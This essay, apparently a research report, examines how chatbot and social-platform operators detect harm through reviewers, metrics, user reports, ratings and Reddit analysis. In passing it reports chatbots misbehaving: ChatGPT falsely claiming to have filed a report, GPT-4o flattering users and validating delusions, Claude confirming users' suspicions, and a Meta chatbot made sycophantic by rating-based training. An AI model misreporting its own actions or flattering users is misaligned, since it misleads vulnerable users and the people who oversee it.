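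Reading private conversations may strain reviewers differently from watching violent videos. The conversations contain less gore, but the reviewer follows one person's despair at length, often without learning what became of them. This seems likely to wear reviewers down, although how much can't be determined from evidence from social platforms. It is also a practical concern for the operator, because experienced reviewers are the ones who recognise unusual cases, and they are hard to replace.

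Rotating reviewers between queues and limiting their hours on the worst material would reduce the strain. Both measures require more staff, so they are hardest to adopt for a team that is already behind. With better sorting, reviewers waste less time but see many more distressing conversations in a day, as when 14% of the conversations in a queue are harmful instead of 0.9%.

### Conversations that reviewers cannot open

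The operator's staff may be unable to read a conversation even when it is dangerous and has been correctly flagged. Zero data retention has this effect for business customers. Where customers hold the logs themselves, their own employees do the review. Those employees know the business better than OpenAI's reviewers would, but they may never have handled a case of suspected violence, and some will have to judge their own colleagues.

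Consumers have fewer such protections, and many don't realise that people may read what they write. The prompts that Cox saw included sensitive personal information. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a 2025 ruling by the European Union's highest court that the company collecting people's data has the duty to inform them. For ChatGPT, that would be OpenAI, not the contractor whose staff read the conversations.

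Keeping human review secret would be a poor way to protect it. A user who learns from a leak that strangers read chats may stop confiding in the chatbot, and the operator would then no longer see the conversations in which people most need help. Clear notice could also deter some users, but they would know what they were agreeing to. Operators could also keep different purposes for review separate, because reading a suicidal person's messages to decide whether to alert someone is easier to justify than reading them to improve the next model's style.

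OpenAI plans to restrict access to conversations much further. In a statement about a court dispute with the New York Times over access to users' chats, OpenAI wrote that its long-term roadmap includes client-side encryption, which scrambles messages on the user's device so that nobody else can read them, not "even OpenAI". Fully automated systems would look for safety problems. Only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life or plans to harm others, might reach a "small, highly vetted team" of reviewers.

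This would protect the privacy of the great majority of users, but it would also make human review depend completely on the software's categories. Staff could no longer sample conversations at random to look for unforeseen harms, or go back to old conversations after a new kind of harm came to light. A reviewer might also see only the passage that the software released, when the decision in a case like Van Rootselaar's could depend on what she had written several days earlier.

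## What social platforms learned about user reports

A conversation that software misses can still reach a reviewer if a user complains about it. Social platforms have much more experience with such complaints than chatbot operators do. In 2016, user reports still led Facebook to most of the posts it removed. Its owner, now called Meta, has since published detailed figures on removals, and leaks and lawsuits have made some of its internal research public.

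### Prevalence and the proactive rate

Meta's preferred measure is prevalence, which it defines as the share of all views on Facebook or Instagram that showed content against its rules. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, staff estimate this share by drawing a sample of views, and people label the post in each one as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same post and a third settles any disagreement. Meta publishes the result as a range, such as 0.18% to 0.20%, with 95% confidence.

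Measuring rare violations requires very large samples. To estimate a prevalence of 0.075% to within 0.005 percentage points, Meta would have to label more than a million randomly sampled views. It reduces this number by sampling more heavily where it expects violations. For the rarest categories, it reports only an upper limit on prevalence.

Because the sample comes from all views, not just flagged ones, prevalence includes violations that both software and users missed, which a count of removals cannot include. But prevalence covers only content that breaks Meta's rules and leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram.

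The proactive rate is calculated only from content a platform removed, so it can be very high even if the platform misses nearly all harmful content. Suppose users publish 1,000 harmful posts and the platform removes 100, of which software found 97 before anyone reported them. The proactive rate is 97%, but recall is only 10% because 900 harmful posts are still up.

Now suppose the platform makes its report button easier to find, and users report another 100 of those posts, which the platform removes. Recall doubles to 20%, while the proactive rate falls to 49%. An operator that judged itself by its proactive rate would conclude that the change had made things worse.

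Meta acknowledges in *Proactive rate* that the measure omits violations the company never detected. The rate also depends on how Meta assigns credit. If a user reports a Facebook page and a reviewer then finds a violating post on it, Meta counts the post as found proactively unless someone reported that specific post. But according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, the company no longer counts a post as found proactively if software detected it first but a user also reported it.

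This weakness became a public dispute in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, leaked internal documents. A Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found, while its own researchers estimated that it removed less than 5% of all hate speech. Gizmodo gives a more precise version of the estimate, in which automated systems removed posts that accounted for 3% to 5% of hate speech views. For content that broke the rules on violence and incitement, the estimate was 0.6%.

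Rosen (2021), Meta's vice president of integrity, replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but conceded that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He preferred to cite prevalence, which had fallen to five in every 10,000 views. He added that when software can't confidently classify a post, Meta may show it to fewer people instead of removing it.

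Both sides' figures could be right, because hate speech can be a tiny share of what people see even if the platform removes very little of it. Rosen is also right that a count of removals ignores posts that Meta made harder to find. But his reply doesn't estimate recall, so it doesn't refute the researchers' estimate.

### What Instagram's users said when asked

Arturo Béjar ran Facebook's user safety work from 2009 to 2015. He returned as a consultant to Instagram in 2019, after his teenage daughter and her friends received unwanted sexual advances on the app. In November 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee, in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), that 51% of Instagram users surveyed had had a bad experience in the past week. Only 1% of those people reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down.

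Out of 100,000 users, then, 51,000 had a bad experience, 510 reported it, and about ten got the content removed. An operator that counted only successful reports would see about one in 5,000 of the bad experiences.

These figures need careful interpretation. Internal slides by Instagram (2024), which became a court exhibit, describe the survey. It ran from 27 June to 8 July 2021 and went to a random sample of users. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by CCDH, a group that campaigns against online abuse, gives the sample size as almost 240,000. The researchers asked each person about five kinds of bad experience, chosen at random from a list of 22. People could answer that each had happened in the last seven days, earlier, or never.

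The list included hate, bullying and self-harm, but also too many adverts, app crashes, and posts that too few people saw, so the 51% is not the share of users who were harmed. The share who had at least one of the 22 experiences must have been higher than 51%, because each person answered only five of the questions. Results for single questions are easier to interpret. CCDH gives 11.9% for unwanted sexual advances and 6.7% for seeing self-harm content.

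The survey's first figures for teenagers were too high. They showed that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. In notes published in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, Béjar explains that this was a share of only those who had already reported some bad experience. About 54% of the age group had, so the figure for the whole group is 54% of 24.4%, or about 13%, which the researchers later adopted.

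The 1% and 2% are less certain than the survey results. They appear without a source in an email that Béjar sent to Zuckerberg in October 2021. When the survey asked people what they had done after a bad experience, the most common response was blocking or muting the account, followed by closing Instagram. Both responses suggest that many users deal with a problem without telling the company, which fits a low reporting rate even if the true rate is not exactly 1%.

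The survey also covered private messages, which Meta's published prevalence figures leave out. Among people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said it had happened in private messages.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, objected that the survey covered users worldwide and did not define unwanted advances precisely, according to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article. The lack of a precise definition matters much less for counting unwanted experiences than it would for counting crimes, because the person who receives a message is the best judge of whether they wanted it.

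Stone also said that Meta had stopped running this survey but ran many others, and that such surveys had led to new features, including a way to silently mute other users (Fung, *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress*). For unwanted content that doesn't break the rules, Meta pointed to its practice of showing borderline posts to fewer people (Ortutay, 2023, *Former Facebook contractor who emailed Zuckerberg about child safety concerns briefs Congress*). That practice applies to users' feeds, so it would not have helped with private messages.

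### Why most reports lead to no removal

Béjar's earlier work at Facebook suggests that the 2% figure may be low because most of what users reported didn't break Instagram's rules, rather than because moderators wrongly rejected nearly every report. By 2015 his team knew that well over 90% of the issues people reported did not technically break the company's rules. If the same was true of Instagram in 2021, moderators who applied the rules perfectly would still have removed less than a tenth of what users reported.

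Many of these reports were about real problems. When Béjar's daughter posted about cars, a stranger told her to get back to the kitchen. The comment upset her badly, but Béjar considered it far from a violation of the platform's rules. Others were about small matters. In Facebook's tests with 13- and 14-year-olds, 71% of those who said a photo was a problem only wanted to remove their name from it or mark it as spam.

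According to Béjar, the reported content looked harmless to outsiders in half of the cases that teenagers described as their most intense bad experiences. One 16-year-old boy reported a post as bullying. Its full text was "I got contacts. No more glasses." The post may have mocked somebody who still wore glasses, or the boy may have pressed the wrong button, but neither a moderator nor a classifier could determine this from the post alone.

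The team responded by asking teenagers what had happened, how they felt and how strongly, then offering help that fitted their answers. In focus groups, teenagers said that "report" suggested authority and trouble, and that "get help" sounded like technical support, so the team changed the link to read "This post is a problem". Béjar testified that the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed the questions rose from 11% to 82% during this work.

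The form covered more kinds of problem by the end, so new wording can't account for the whole increase. Facebook ran a better test in late 2012, when it randomly assigned about 400,000 teenagers to the old or the new version. The new version raised completion only from 77% to 80%, but it raised the share of photo complaints that ended in a report to Facebook from 3% to 10%, and the share for written posts from 8% to 15%. Both groups used the same platform at the same time, so the design of the form caused the difference. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of the amount of harm unless the form has stayed the same.

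### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would use its automated filters mainly for illegal content and severe violations, and would wait for a user report before acting on less severe ones. The filters would also need much higher confidence before removing anything. He said this was a trade-off and that "we're going to catch less bad stuff". Béjar told Fortune (2025) that the change to the filters worried him more than the end of Meta's fact-checking programme, which had drawn most of the attention, because Meta would now wait for reports about self-harm, bullying and harassment.

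The change works as a rough natural experiment because Meta stopped using software to look for some kinds of violation but kept publishing the same measures. If user reports were a good substitute for software, the prevalence of violations should have stayed about the same.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the prevalence of violating content on Facebook rose in only two categories. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, or about one more view in every 10,000, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%.

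Removals fell much further. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018. Spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter. The proactive rate also fell in several categories, as one would expect when software does less of the detection.

Meta's main success was in reducing mistaken removals. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, and that it had halved mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By August the reduction was more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). But a platform can halve its mistakes just by removing half as much. If it goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 500 with 75, 15% of its removals are still mistakes.

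Precision gives a fairer picture than a count of mistakes because it is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* explains that the company estimates it by having people relabel a sample of removed content. The first worldwide figures, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), were just over 90% for Facebook and 87% for Instagram. The December 2024 estimate implies precision of 80% to 90%, though it left out large spam attacks. So precision probably improved, but by much less than a 75% fall in mistakes suggests.

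Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% in six months. Meta credits this drop to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement, not to user reports.

The figures have changed most for violent and graphic content. The table shows its prevalence on Facebook, including figures from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

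| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More people shared it, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence has roughly tripled since the policy changed, but it is impossible to say how much of the rise the policy caused. Meta attributed an increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its effort to reduce mistakes. The third-quarter jump is harder to interpret because the people who label the samples were working differently by then. If they now recognise violations they used to miss, the earlier figures were too low and the real increase is smaller than reported. Meta could settle this by having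 its current staff relabel a sample from 2024.

Meta also rewrote its hate speech policy at the same time as it changed enforcement, allowing some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it used to forbid. Posts that became acceptable in January 2025 no longer counted in the prevalence figures, even if just as many people saw them and were just as hurt by them. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, argues that the reported stability therefore probably doesn't reflect what is happening on the platforms. This objection is fair for hate speech but weaker for graphic content, where the figures rose anyway.

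Teenagers were a partial exception, since Meta said it would keep hiding bullying and some other harmful content from them without waiting for a report. The results therefore show little about what happens when a platform relies on teenagers to report such content.

The experiment suggests that user reports did not fully replace the automated filters. If users had reported everything the filters stopped looking for, removals would not have fallen so far. Part of the fall came from fewer mistaken removals and from leaving up posts that the rules now allow, neither of which is a loss in recall under Meta's rules. The figures don't show how large that part was.

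### Notices under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let anyone notify them of illegal content. Platforms must publish how many notices they received, what kinds of illegal content the notices alleged, and what action they took. They must also report what they removed on their own initiative and how they detected it. In principle, readers can use these reports to compare notices with software as ways of detecting each kind of illegal content.

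The comparison is rough because a notice under the Act alleges that something is illegal, while an ordinary report may say only that a post is cruel or breaks the platform's rules. Companies also divide up their data differently. In its report on Facebook for April to September 2024, Meta (2024) notes that it could not always separate Facebook's figures from those of its other services.

Reports under an older German law, the Network Enforcement Act, show how much such figures depend on the reporting form. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed or blocked 27% of about 215,000 items that people reported under the law. Twitter acted on 11% of about 265,000, and Facebook on 21% of only about 1,700. Facebook had put its form for these complaints on a separate page that was hard to find. In 2019, the German authorities fined it €2 million for publishing incomplete figures.

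Reports led to action much more often in Germany than the 2% of the time given in Béjar's email. People who fill in a legal form have probably thought about whether the content is illegal, while someone who taps a button under a post may only want it to go away. A high action rate may therefore mean the form discourages people with less clear-cut complaints, including some who have been harmed.

Meta's proactive rates, the share of removed content it finds before users report it, suggest which categories depend on reports. The rate was 92% for scam adverts in 2025 and reaches 99% for some other categories. Bullying has been much harder for software to detect. In the third quarter of 2021, Facebook's rate for bullying was only 59%. Whether a remark is bullying often depends on who made it, and the target is best placed to judge that. Defamation and breaches of privacy pose a similar problem.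 For example, software can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

### False and coordinated reports

When a platform acts on user reports, people can file false ones to silence each other. In December 2021 Meta described a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against activists and critics of the government. Some members set up fake accounts in a target's name, then reported the real account as the impostor.

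Counting reports as votes makes them easy to abuse. If a platform hides any post that receives 50 reports, a group with 50 accounts can hide whatever it likes, while a cruel post that only a class of 30 pupils can see will never reach the threshold. Platforms are safer if a report only leads to a review, and the number of reports affects how soon the review happens. But reviews cost money, so a large campaign of false reports can still delay the review of genuine ones.

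Another defence is to give more weight to people whose earlier reports proved correct. Facebook told the Washington Post in 2018 that it had begun to score users' reliability in this way, because some people reported news stories as false when they merely disagreed with them. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit clearly unfounded notices, and then to suspend the handling of their notices.

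It is hard to say how common false reports are, and the best large study covers only copyright. In 2016 Jennifer Urban and two colleagues examined a sample drawn from more than 100 million requests to remove links, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% of the requests targeted material that did not match the copyrighted work, and another 28% raised clear questions about their validity. Companies had sent most of these automatically, so the errors came more from flawed software than from malice.

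Malicious reports are also different from mistaken ones. More than 90% of the issues reported to Facebook broke no rule, but the examples involve teenagers who were upset or embarrassed, not people abusing the reporting system. If a platform lowered a user's reliability score every time a report led to no removal, it would soon be ignoring many of the people Béjar's team was trying to help.

### What carries over to private chatbots

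Chatbot users probably also report few of their bad experiences, although the 1% figure does not apply to them. They might be more likely to complain because, unlike Instagram users who saw a hateful post, they can't leave the reporting to somebody else. But they may also blame themselves for a bad answer or just close the window. Chatbot operators should expect to hear about a small fraction of bad experiences and should not assume that users who don't complain are satisfied. They can also ask a random sample of users about their experiences, which is how Béjar got his best evidence.

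The finding that most reported content breaks no rule matters even more for chatbots. On a social platform, a moderator who finds no violation has a good reason to leave the post up, because the user who posted it has a right to say it. A chatbot's answer is not another user's speech, so if a grieving user complains that a reply was callous, the operator can change how the model responds without silencing anybody. An operator that closed every complaint without a violation would miss most of what it could learn from its users.

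Operators should also ask what the user felt and what happened afterwards, as Facebook's redesigned form did. A transcript may look as harmless as the post about contact lenses, and the user may be the only person who can explain why it was harmful.

Prevalence is the more useful of Meta's two measures for a chatbot operator, which would count conversations instead of views. Meta excludes private conversations from its samples, but they are nearly all a chatbot operator has to sample. The operator would need people or model judges to examine conversations that nobody had flagged, which would reduce users' privacy. These reviewers should look for harm as well as rule violations, because otherwise a rule change could lower the measured prevalence without reducing harm.

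Coordinated reporting is a smaller threat to chatbots than to social platforms, except where users share conversations or post to a public feed. If the operator trains its models on user ratings, a group of users could also skew the models by giving high ratings to answers that suit its cause.

Meta now waits for user reports before acting on less severe violations, but doing the same with a chatbot would be riskier. Someone insulted on Facebook usually notices and dislikes it, while a user like Allan Brooks sees nothing to report until he stops believing the chatbot.

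## Complaints and ratings from users of AI products

A complaint helps an operator only if six things happen in turn. A chatbot harms a user, the user notices, and the user blames the chatbot. The user then finds a way to report it, staff understand the report, and somebody counts it together with similar ones. Some users drop out at every step, and the losses multiply, as in this invented example:

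| Step | Share that passes | Users left |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot harms the user | | 1,000 |
| The user notices | 50% | 500 |
| The user blames the chatbot | 60% | 300 |
| The user finds a way to report it, and does | 10% | 30 |
| Staff understand the report | 80% | 24 |
| Somebody counts it with similar reports | 50% | 12 |

The operator gets a usable record of 12 out of 1,000 harms. A better complaint form could double or triple that number, but the 500 users who never noticed the harm still wouldn't report it.

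### Where complaints get lost

Some users notice a harm only long afterwards. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who at first enjoys food recommendations based on their culture but later sees them as stereotyping. By then the operator may have deleted the conversation.

Users who notice harm may doubt that the product is at fault, and the company may encourage that doubt. A few of the people interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of AI companions, had tried to report harm and were deflected, blamed or ignored. One said a lead developer had answered complaints in a forum by telling users, "you must have said it somewhere, and the AI picked up on it". A few interviews can't show how common this is, but a user who gets that answer is unlikely to complain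 again.

Users who want to report harm may also lack a suitable tool for doing so. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features, most of them popular, and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. Many of the others used a general satisfaction survey or bug report with few changes. The lists of problems that users could choose from always included poor quality, such as irrelevant or inaccurate answers, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content, and some placed these options in a submenu.

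Frik and colleagues, who worked with the online marketplace eBay, also watched 13 of its users try to report invented problems. People readily clicked the thumbs-down for an unhelpful answer. When the problem seemed serious, some searched the menus for a way to report it because they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. Others expected to report it to the chatbot itself. This is risky because a chatbot may wrongly say it has filed a report, as ChatGPT did to Allan Brooks when it had no way to file one.

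The design of a feedback tool also influences what people report. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and analysed the chatbot's feedback buttons and text boxes. They concluded that these features encouraged quick comments on how well an answer performed and discouraged discussion among users. People who can't discuss their experiences with each other will find it harder to tell a one-off mistake from a pattern.

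Even when a user reports a harm, the person who reads the report may not understand it. In *WeAudit* (2025), ordinary users tested generative AI and reported harms through a structured form. Other people could understand why the reporter found the output harmful about 80% of the time. The participants were looking for harm and had a form designed to help them explain it. Complaints that people type in anger or distress are probably harder to follow.

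### How few answers get a rating

Ratings take much less effort than complaints, but they are still rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers 372 software developers who used Google's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in about 2% of conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users add by holding a finger on the message.

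At such rates, ratings can hardly detect a rare harm. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 harms somebody and that users rate harmful answers as often as any others, 0.6% of the time. A million answers would include 100 harmful ones, and users would rate, on average, fewer than one of them. Upset users may rate more often, but even at ten times the normal rate, the operator would have only six ratings of harmful answers among about 6,000 ratings in total.

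Users express their reactions far more often in their next message than through the rating buttons. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of each developer's reply to the assistant. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, so this method found feedback more than 13 times as often as the ratings did. When two researchers checked a sample, the model's label matched theirs for 85% of the negative messages and 69% of the positive ones.

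Like OpenAI's search for users whose mood worsens, this method works only if the user writes again. In a third of the conversations, the developer sent only one message and may have either got what they wanted or given up.

### Letters about wonderful conversations

Users have alerted companies to harms that their automated monitoring did not cover. According to a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. These emails were among the first signs that the chatbot was drawing some people into delusions. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, not distress.

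The people who wrote these emails were thrilled with the product, so a support desk that sorted mail into faults and praise would have filed them under praise. Usage figures would have been just as reassuring, because the updates that changed ChatGPT's manner also made people use it more. The number of strangers writing to the company's leaders with much the same extraordinary story should have stood out.

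That month OpenAI also had results from a study in which its safety researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the suggestion made no progress for months. The study couldn't show that heavy use caused the bad outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. Together with the emails, though, it was a reason to examine long conversations.

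The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

In April 2025, a month after the emails, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It withdrew the update about a week after complaints began to spread online, a much faster response than the emails had received. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the accounts of delusions that people were posting on Reddit at about the same time, which led to no such decisive action. The flattery affected nearly everyone, and a screenshot of it was funny or alarming at a glance. Likes and reposts on Twitter gave a rough count of how many people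 agreed. The delusions had developed over weeks, and each Reddit post was about one person's experience.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation, that OpenAI could fix the flattery by restoring the old model but had no similarly easy fix for the delusions. Both explanations are plausible, but an operator that waits for complaints to go viral will hear mainly about harms that are common and easy to show in a screenshot.

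Asking people directly about harm also uncovers problems that develop more slowly. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted through an online survey between August 2025 and February 2026. Many described delusional beliefs, a chatbot that seemed to confirm them, and intensive use. Affected users submitted only 95 of the accounts. Family members, friends and partners submitted the other 90, which suggests that an operator could miss a lot by listening only to its own customers. The researchers did not verify the accounts, and people chose to take part because they had a harm to report, so the survey gives examples of what can go wrong but cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

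### What 575,000 Reddit posts revealed

Many people describe a bad experience with AI in public without contacting the company. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google and the University of Edinburgh, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The posts came from the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harms.

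A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, did most of the work in four steps:

1. It picked out about 575,000 posts that described a harm from AI or serious distress about one.
2. It labelled each post with six facts, including who suffered the harm, who was using the AI and how serious the author thought it was, and wrote a short summary.
3. It extracted short descriptions of problems from the summaries, merged those that meant the same, and arranged the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
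4. It assigned every post to one or more of these.

Two researchers checked a sample at each stage. For the first step, they read 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. They reported precision of 70% and recall of 97%, which corresponds to 15 wrongly accepted posts and one wrongly rejected. The recall figure is too high for the full collection, because the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it accepted. If one in 50 of the rejected posts was relevant, the model discarded roughly 100,000 relevant posts and kept about 400,000, which puts recall nearer 80%. A single error is too little evidence for a reliable estimate. The precision figure also implies that some 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts don't describe an AI harm, although Rowe and colleagues expected the later steps to remove some of these.

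The later labels were mostly reliable. The summaries were factually correct in 93% of cases, and 89% of the category labels in a small sample were correct. The model was least accurate at identifying who had been using the AI (67%), partly because many posts are vague about it.

User frustration was the largest category, at 45% of the posts, and much of it was about routine faults. Invented or inaccurate answers accounted for 16% and psychological distress for 14%. A company that ranked its problems by number of posts would therefore put user frustration ahead of psychological distress.

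Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a list of 24 kinds of risk that experts had compiled. Theirs fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, among them the concentration of power. Few people post about a harm that they can't trace to a particular product. In the other direction, the posts revealed several harms that the expert list lacked:

- grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion
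- products that use people's data for training without proper consent
- unfair treatment of gig workers, such as delivery drivers, by the software that sets their pay
- extra work for employees whose managers impose AI tools before the tools are ready

The posts also raise four distinct privacy concerns that the MIT list groups into one category: leaks of personal information, leaks of business secrets, training without consent, and surveillance. Separating them is more useful to an operator because each has a different remedy. One person had discussed intrusive thoughts with a chatbot, then deleted the chats and the account, and was still terrified that the conversations would leak. Monitoring conversations would not have revealed that fear, because it took hold after the user had left.

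Grief over the loss of AI companions is the clearest case of early detection. About 8,500 Reddit posts described it, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. The reaction appeared in the data within days, sooner than it would have in an incident database that relies on news reports. Expert lists can take months or years to revise. OpenAI had little need of Reddit data to detect the anger in August, which was strong enough that the company temporarily restored GPT-4o. The method would be more useful for a smaller product or a less vocal group of users.

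Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and more than 70% of the posts concern harm to the person posting. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who don't post or people harmed by someone else's use of AI. Rowe and colleagues describe their method as a scouting tool, which seems right. An operator could also apply it to its own support tickets, and would at least know how many customers it had.

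### When users approve of what may harm them

Complaints at least come from people who think something is wrong. Ratings can point in the opposite direction. *Who's in Charge?* is the best evidence of this, and its method matters for how far to trust it. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways in which Claude might disempower a user:

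- distorting beliefs, as when Claude confirms that the user is the target of a conspiracy
- distorting value judgments, as when the user lets Claude decide whether a partner is a bad person
- distorting actions, as when the user sends messages on a sensitive personal matter exactly as Claude wrote them

A small model first removed conversations where none of this could arise, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. With only four levels, this is a loose test, since a rating of "mild" counts as a success even when the human chose "moderate".

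Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds were rarer. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. Most often it agreed too readily with what users already suspected, and they built on its agreement. These users were getting the answers they hoped for, so high ratings are unsurprising.

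To study ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each kind of distortion, they compared the share of thumbs-up among all ratings with the share for the whole sample. They did the same for conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened:

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up |
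|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | Above average |
| Potential to distort value judgments | Above average |
| Potential to distort actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs of distorted value judgments | Well below average |
| Signs of actions against the user's own values | Well below average |

In one group of about 50 conversations, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or cancelling subscriptions. Most still held the beliefs and had not noticed a problem. In another group of about 50, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many of these users did notice a problem and immediately regretted sending the messages, with some writing, "It wasn't me."

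These findings do not show that ratings reliably catch the second kind of harm. The software recognised distorted actions largely by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it down. That group would not include someone who sent a damaging message and never connected it with the quarrel that followed.

The researchers give several cautions of their own:

- Most of the measurements concern the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely reveals a user's real values or what they did next.
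- A rating covers a whole conversation, so the user may have liked some other part of it.
- Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.
- The sample contains only people who chose to rate, and only users of Claude.

They did check whether the subject of the conversation explained the high ratings, and found the same pattern across subjects.

Changes in ratings over time are also hard to interpret. In the rated sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose during 2025, most sharply around June. The researchers couldn't say why. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Or, as models improved, fewer people may have rated answers down for simple incompetence, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the rated sample. The same could happen with any operator's complaints,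 with one category growing as a share of the total only because another has shrunk.

Meta found a similar bias in the Love reaction, a heart that users can give to a chatbot's answer. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which answers would receive one. The model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, and filtering the training data barely helped. They then trained versions of the chatbot to earn more hearts. In a live test, the most aggressively trained version received 28% more hearts than the original, but its tone became more bubbly and it scored worse on helpfulness and safety. When this training went too far, the chatbot repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

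An operator can use ratings to find clumsy or unhelpful answers, but training a model on the ratings is riskier. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's excessive flattery in part to this kind of training.

### From separate reports to an estimate

The last step is to count similar reports together, because one strange conversation may be a fluke but 200 similar ones suggest a fault in the product. Dai and colleagues propose a way to do this called "aggregated individual reporting". People report their own experiences with a particular system, somebody combines the reports as they arrive, and certain patterns trigger action that the organisation running the scheme has the power to take. That organisation could be the operator, a business customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator.

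One model for collecting complaints about AI products is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, to which patients and doctors report possible side effects. Its staff look for vaccines with unusually many reports of the same problem. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the reports showed that the added risk was concentrated in younger men, which no single case could have revealed.

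The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from patterns in those complaints, although academics have found worrying patterns in the same data. A chatbot operator whose support staff close tickets one at a time would have the same weakness.

#### The effect of reporting bias

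Reports don't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows what share of harmed people report it. They can sometimes show that one group is harmed more than others, and *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) works out the conditions under which they can.

Suppose that teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users but file 17.5% of the reports. They report 1.75 times as often as the average user. Either the chatbot harms them more often, or they are readier to report, or both:

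relative reporting = relative risk × relative readiness to report.

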